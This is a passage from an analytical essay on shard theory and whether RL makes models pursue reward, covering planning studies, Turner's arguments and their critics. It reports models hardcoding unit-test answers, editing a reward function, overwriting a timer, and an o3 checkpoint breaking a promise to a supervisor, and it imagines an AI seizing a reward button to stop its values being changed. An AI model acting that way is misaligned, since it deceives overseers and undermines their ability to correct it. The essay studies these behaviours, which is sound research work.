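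Language models allow a closer comparison, because developers often release a model both before and after further training. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared two versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B, a "base" version with only pretraining and an instruction-tuned one. They split each model's activity into features, many of which correspond to a word or concept, and counted a feature as planning if it passed two tests:

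- It promotes a word that will appear later in the output.
- Suppressing it early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and stops the later word from appearing.

In one programming task, the tuned model had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. As the model wrote "digits", a feature for "sort" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model started a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed.

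Nainani and colleagues took 60 programming tasks that the tuned model could solve and could classify 24 of them. The tuned model planned on 13 and improvised on the other 11, choosing each word as it came. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned on those too, but badly. On the digits task it aimed for "max" instead of "sort". On another it had both a correct and an incorrect target, and suppressing the incorrect one led it to the right formula. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

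This gives limited support to Turner's tentative view that RL ties together abilities from pretraining. The sample is small, and the team selected tasks that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could only do as well or worse. The comparison also covers instruction tuning as a whole and doesn't isolate any RL. A word a few places ahead is a very modest goal compared with the ones that worry Turner.

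In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how planning varies with model size, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and to prepare the text in between. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should choose "an" because "accountant" is coming. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and suppressing its features for the coming word lowered its accuracy on those cases.

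Longer plans were rare. When the researchers activated features for a different rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models tested switched to it up to about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words had. An earlier study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, prepares a line for its rhyme, so the limit may be specific to these smaller models.

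Hanna and Ameisen also suggest how RL might encourage planning. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" when it predicts the next word, so training penalizes its failure to look ahead only slightly. In on-policy RL, the model has to continue from its own "a", which may lower its score. This makes Turner's vague point about on-policy training much more specific, but it is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving one copy of a pretrained model on-policy RL and another copy more text prediction, then looking for planning in both.

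### Whether shards would merge into a single goal

Even if training first produces a collection of shards, they might not stay separate. In 2024 a commenter asked Turner whether a shard-based system would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer, which rates every outcome on one scale and picks the action with the best average result. Turner thought many would, but he called this "a somewhat mild statement".

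Turner imagined starting out with one shard that steers him towards caring for dogs and another that steers him towards acquiring diamonds. The dog shard sometimes makes him daydream about dogs at work, which makes him do worse in life. Without the daydreaming, he could look after more dogs and acquire more diamonds, so both shards would push him to change. Given enough time and the ability to modify himself, he would move towards a way of making decisions that didn't undermine his own goals.

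Turner expects the original shards to constrain the resulting utility function, which he thinks would serve the values that were already there. The shards wouldn't agree to a utility function if they could foresee that maximizing it would fill the universe with "dog-squiggles" and "diamond-squiggles", degenerate objects that merely count as dogs and diamonds. They also wouldn't spend much effort on rules for bizarre situations they never expected to meet.

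The commenter still worried that shards might not be very smart and could choose a bad utility function by mistake, or that they might choose one that suits the AI but not people. Competition could also force shard-based systems to become more like maximizers before they were ready. The risk of a mistake is a particular problem for Turner's safeguard, because shards can reject only the bad consequences they foresee.

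In the same discussion, Turner separated two claims that he thought people conflated. He accepts that people will eventually have AIs that act autonomously to achieve certain tasks, and that AI can learn to plan over long horizons, especially if developers train it to. He rejects the claim that real systems will have the specific internal structure that classic alignment theory assumes, such as one fixed objective that applies in every situation. But his own dogs-and-diamonds argument allows a system to approach that structure over time. Another critic complained that advocates of shard theory were so keen to rebut the picture of the rational maximizer that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. The maze and Sokoban studies can't answer that question, because neither network could modify itself in the way Turner's argument requires.

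## Whether the word reward has misled people

When Turner advises against the word "agent", he assumes that a loaded name can change what researchers conclude. The best-documented test of that assumption is "reward", a word he has criticised since 2022. Several people, including Turner, have described how it affected their own thinking.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the common expectation that a system trained by RL will come to want reward. High reward strengthens the computations that led to an action, whatever those computations were about, and the network doesn't have to represent the reward at all.

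Turner's example is an AI that learns to put trash in a trash can. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and each press triggers an update. While the AI works, its computations are probably about the trash, so the updates strengthen rules such as grabbing any trash in the centre of its view. Turner doubts the AI would press the button itself if it later found out what the button does, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash, not a tendency to make decisions for the sake of the button. A clever enough AI would also foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to put away less trash, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone. But Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, pointed out that the AI might still seize the button to stop people from changing its values.

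Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. He argued that RL selects for anything that always accompanies a high score just as strongly as for the score itself, so this selection alone is not a reason to expect reward optimizers. If the goal in training is the only red object, for example, RL also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

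This reply refutes the claim that RL *must* produce reward optimizers, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely. The more varied the tasks, the fewer things they have in common besides the score. Turner himself noted that training on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets might strengthen thoughts about reward, because those thoughts could help with every task.

### Which algorithms the argument covers

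Some algorithms do find the reward wherever it is. Value iteration keeps a table with the value of every state and repeatedly recalculates each entry from its neighbours:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the mouse's corridor has an extra cell to the left of cell 1, with a button worth 10 points. The cheese in cell 5 is worth 1 point, and a trial ends when the mouse reaches either. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going right from cell 4 to the cheese is worth 1, and going left to the button, which takes four moves, is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. Value iteration sends the mouse left even if it has never been near the button, because the algorithm works from a full description of the corridor.

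REINFORCE learns only from moves the mouse makes. If the mouse already goes right every time, it never collects the 10 points, and no update favours the button. Turner makes the same point about people, whose brains don't force them to cross the world for a drug they have never tried.

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. The writer gwern objected that this leaves out too much of RL. Sutton and Barto's textbook starts with "bandit" problems, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, and gwern thinks reward is plainly the target there. He also thinks reward is the target for humans and current language models.

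According to gwern, the claim can fail even for policy gradient methods, because they can train a network that itself learns from reward. In his example, a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network learns to choose left, and keeps choosing left if someone swaps the levers' rewards after training. But if the network is recurrent, receives a record of its past rewards, and was trained through repeated swaps, it picks the wrong lever about five times and then switches, even though its weights are fixed.

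The example shows that nobody can tell from the name of the training algorithm whether the resulting policy will pursue reward. Turner makes a similar point about agentic cognition. But the only task in the lever example is getting reward, so it can't show a network giving up another task to get it.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes policies trained with PPO that had a task to solve and a separate, built-in "need" signal they could relieve on their own. In both tasks tested, the policies relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. Although they earned reward this way, they weren't maximising it, because solving the task was the optimal behaviour at every setting the researchers checked. They seem to have learned an easy rewarded action, which Turner's account allows for. In 2022 he advised keeping the reward button away from an AI until it could understand what pressing the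 button would do.

### Evidence that the word misleads

Turner says he believed throughout his doctorate that trained policies try to maximise reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay on LessWrong, had made the same mistake. He said it helped when Turner replaced "reward" with "cognition-updater", a deliberately unattractive name for the same number. His report is useful evidence because it comes from someone other than Turner.

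Turner also described a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that RL by default trains systems to maximise reward. When Turner challenged him, Bengio was incredulous. A commenter suggested that they had misunderstood each other, since Bengio might have meant only that *training* searches for a policy with high reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the trained policies. But Bengio's next slide cited a paper arguing that advanced systems would interfere with how they receive reward, so he had an argument for his view and wasn't just relying on the word "reward".

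The effect of the word is hard to separate from the effect of the mathematics. RL algorithms search for a policy that maximises expected reward, and a student could mistake that objective for the policy's own aim whatever the quantity was called.

Turner's title may have misled people too, since readers can remember a slogan and forget its qualifications. Järviniemi later worried that readers of his review would conclude that models are unlikely to behave as if they optimise for reward, when he thinks some forms of that behaviour are very likely. Gwern was harsher, complaining that readers come away with "a grossly inflated belief" about how widely the essay applies.

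In 2023, Turner proposed replacing "reward" with "reinforcement" and "optimal policy" with "reinforcement-maximizing policy". He thought "reward" suggested something pleasant that the policy would seek, while "optimal" made a policy sound good and smart. One reader found "reinforcement-maximizing" odd, because reinforcement suggests updates, and a policy that already scores as highly as possible has stopped updating.

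Somebody who tried Turner's vocabulary had trouble replacing "negative reward". In behaviourist psychology, reinforcement always makes behaviour more common, and "negative reinforcement" does so by removing something unpleasant. Psychologists call the opposite of reinforcement "punishment", which is as loaded a word as "reward". Turner conceded that "reward" was hard to avoid here. This gap in his vocabulary matters because negative scores, such as the Sokoban network's penalty for each step, are routine in RL.

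### Criticising words or arguments

In a 2024 essay Turner extended his complaint to many other terms, including "value function", "optimization pressure" and "attention". He drew on a 1976 memo by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who mocked programmers for giving a program's main loop a name like "understand". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Turner added that much of the case for AI accident risk came down to "a set of subtle word games".

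Many commenters agreed that the terms can mislead, but some thought Turner should criticise arguments instead of vocabulary. One of them uses "expectation" to mean a probability-weighted average, not a feeling of anticipation, and didn't want to have to prove that every time. This commenter said that if a word has led someone to a wrong conclusion, a critic should be able to rewrite the argument in neutral terms and point to the faulty step.

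Another commenter applied this test to a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI trained with human feedback eventually takes power from people. The commenter said Cotra's argument would still stand if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner disagreed. He thought that without the word, it was harder to justify singling out particular goals the AI might pursue.

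Cotra's worry still applies after the substitution, because an AI could still learn to pursue something that accompanied reinforcement in training. Turner is right that this doesn't specify what the AI would pursue, so predicting a specific goal needs further support. But that doesn't reduce the case for AI risk to wordplay. As the same commenter pointed out, misleading terms are a different problem from bad arguments, and only weak evidence of them.

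A third commenter recommended asking for concrete examples rather than definitions, because people's definitions often don't match how they use a word. If somebody says that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world", the listener can ask for an example and might hear about an AI that tries to make as many left shoes as possible. The listener can then ask whether any system resembling current AI would "want" shoes in that way.

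Turner's substitutes can be very long, such as "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations" for "optimal". Critics said such phrases take up working memory that people need to follow an argument or have new thoughts. Turner agreed that this phrase was impractical in conversation, but said that with use the mind compresses a long phrase into a single concept.

Somebody suggested "converged" as a shorter alternative. Another reader objected that the word implies training inevitably reaches the best policy, but withdrew the objection after being reminded that the mathematical term doesn't imply this. Even a well-defined replacement can carry an unwanted connotation.

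### Reward hacking

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by hardcoding the answers to unit tests. Researchers called this "reward hacking", and people asked Turner whether it refuted his 2022 essay. In a December 2025 post he said it didn't, because the phrase covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system scores well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding answers. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner's essay was about reward optimization, and he thinks almost everything observed in language models has been specification gaming.

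Turner nearly got this wrong himself. He drafted a post admitting that some of the essay's predictions had failed, then remembered that they weren't about specification gaming. He blames the word "reward" in "reward hacking", and doubts he would have seen a conflict if people had said instead that models game specifications.

This is the most specific evidence for Turner's premise because it involves an identifiable error by an expert on the essay in question. But the diagnosis is his own, and the word misled him about what he had claimed, not about how a network works.

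Others have found "reward hacking" confusing for a different reason. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes between RL strengthening unwanted behaviour that scores well and a model cheating on an assigned task. Either can happen without the other, and they call for different remedies. In a reply, a reader quoted a footnote by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR uses the phrase for any cheating, but says in the footnote that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations.

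Turner cites an Anthropic experiment as evidence that models don't optimize reward. Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, and by Turner's count Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, but a model could choose actions because they score well without ever touching the scoring mechanism. Turner says there is no experimental data on that possibility.

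A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If a model writes that an action will bring more reward, it may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating a phrase it learned from texts about AI. It may also want reward, either as a means to another goal or for its own sake.

Turner retracted one argument from 2022. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began pursuing it early in RL, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. But a language model has already read about reward during pretraining, so RL could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Partly for this reason, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously, and he would count himself wrong if someone published a result showing an RL-trained system that meets three conditions:

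- **Choice:** offered either a higher reward signal without task completion or task completion without a higher signal, it picks the signal more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
- **Origin:** the behaviour comes from standard RL, not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- **Target:** it tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

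A second, stricter prediction also requires evidence that the model isn't just copying what it has read about misbehaving AIs. Even the first prediction is narrower than Turner's 2022 definition because of its condition about the target. Under that definition, a reward optimizer doesn't have to tamper with anything or even represent reward.

One commenter doubted that the distinction mattered much in practice, because a model that does whatever would score well behaves like a true reward optimizer except in the rare case where it can overwrite the score. The commenter added that after training there may be no score to overwrite. Somebody replied that developers who expected a true reward optimizer would put more effort into protecting the reward function, and that models that keep learning during use might still receive rewards. The commenter accepted the point about continued learning.

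It can also be hard to tell what counts as tampering with the reward. Another reader recalled an AI that had to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Whether this counts depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or only supplies it with information.

### What models do when they are told what the grader wants

A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, measured something between Turner's two categories. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper cites Turner's essay for the point that a model can score well without representing reward at all. A forum version of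 the paper gives the example of a boat-racing policy that circled endlessly to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race.

Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. They did this instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might recognise such a statement as a test. If the documents described only the grader, a model might also infer that users wanted the same thing. The documents therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and the other party its opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

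$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ is the grader and $D$ the other party.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late checkpoint, or saved version, of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run without safety training. After learning from documents that the grader rewarded task completion and the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. After learning the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 between the two checkpoints. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that it became honest when it learned that the grader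 rewarded honesty.

The gap also grew for harmless choices of coding style, on average across 14 evaluations and four checkpoints. It grew no matter which party opposed the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints weren't simply better at following whatever the documents described. The increase was less consistent on some evaluations, and all the checkpoints came from a single training run.

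To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL to cheat on coding tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average grader gap on one style choice was 33 points without this training and 86 with it. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 2 points without the training and 15 with it. The measure worked less well on a version of gpt-oss-120b that the team had trained to please users. That model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, which the team attributes to weak training. Changes in the gap are therefore more informative than its absolute size.

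The study weakens Turner's claim that RL-trained systems won't primarily optimize the reward signal, because it shows that RL can make a model more responsive to what it believes the grader wants, much as Turner's retraction allows. But it supports his claim that reward isn't *by definition* a policy's goal, since the early and late checkpoints had both been through RL and responded to the grader to very different degrees.

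The study also doesn't meet the criteria for his prediction. The o3 checkpoints may satisfy the condition about origin, since the documents described what the grader rewarded without showing any model acting on it. But the main tests never made a model choose between reward and completing its task. In the promise test, the grader rewarded completion, and in the coding-style test, a program could work equally well in either style. One checkpoint came closer when a user asked for a random odd number and a note said that a grader rewarded even numbers. It answered 4. The researchers selected that transcript as an illustration, so it can't establish a rate above 70%.

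The condition about the target is further from being met. The models tried to satisfy the grader, not to alter the score or deceive the process that assigned it. The measure can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal. Under Turner's criteria, a model that breaks its promises because it believes the grader rewards finished tasks doesn't count as a reward optimizer, however often it does so.
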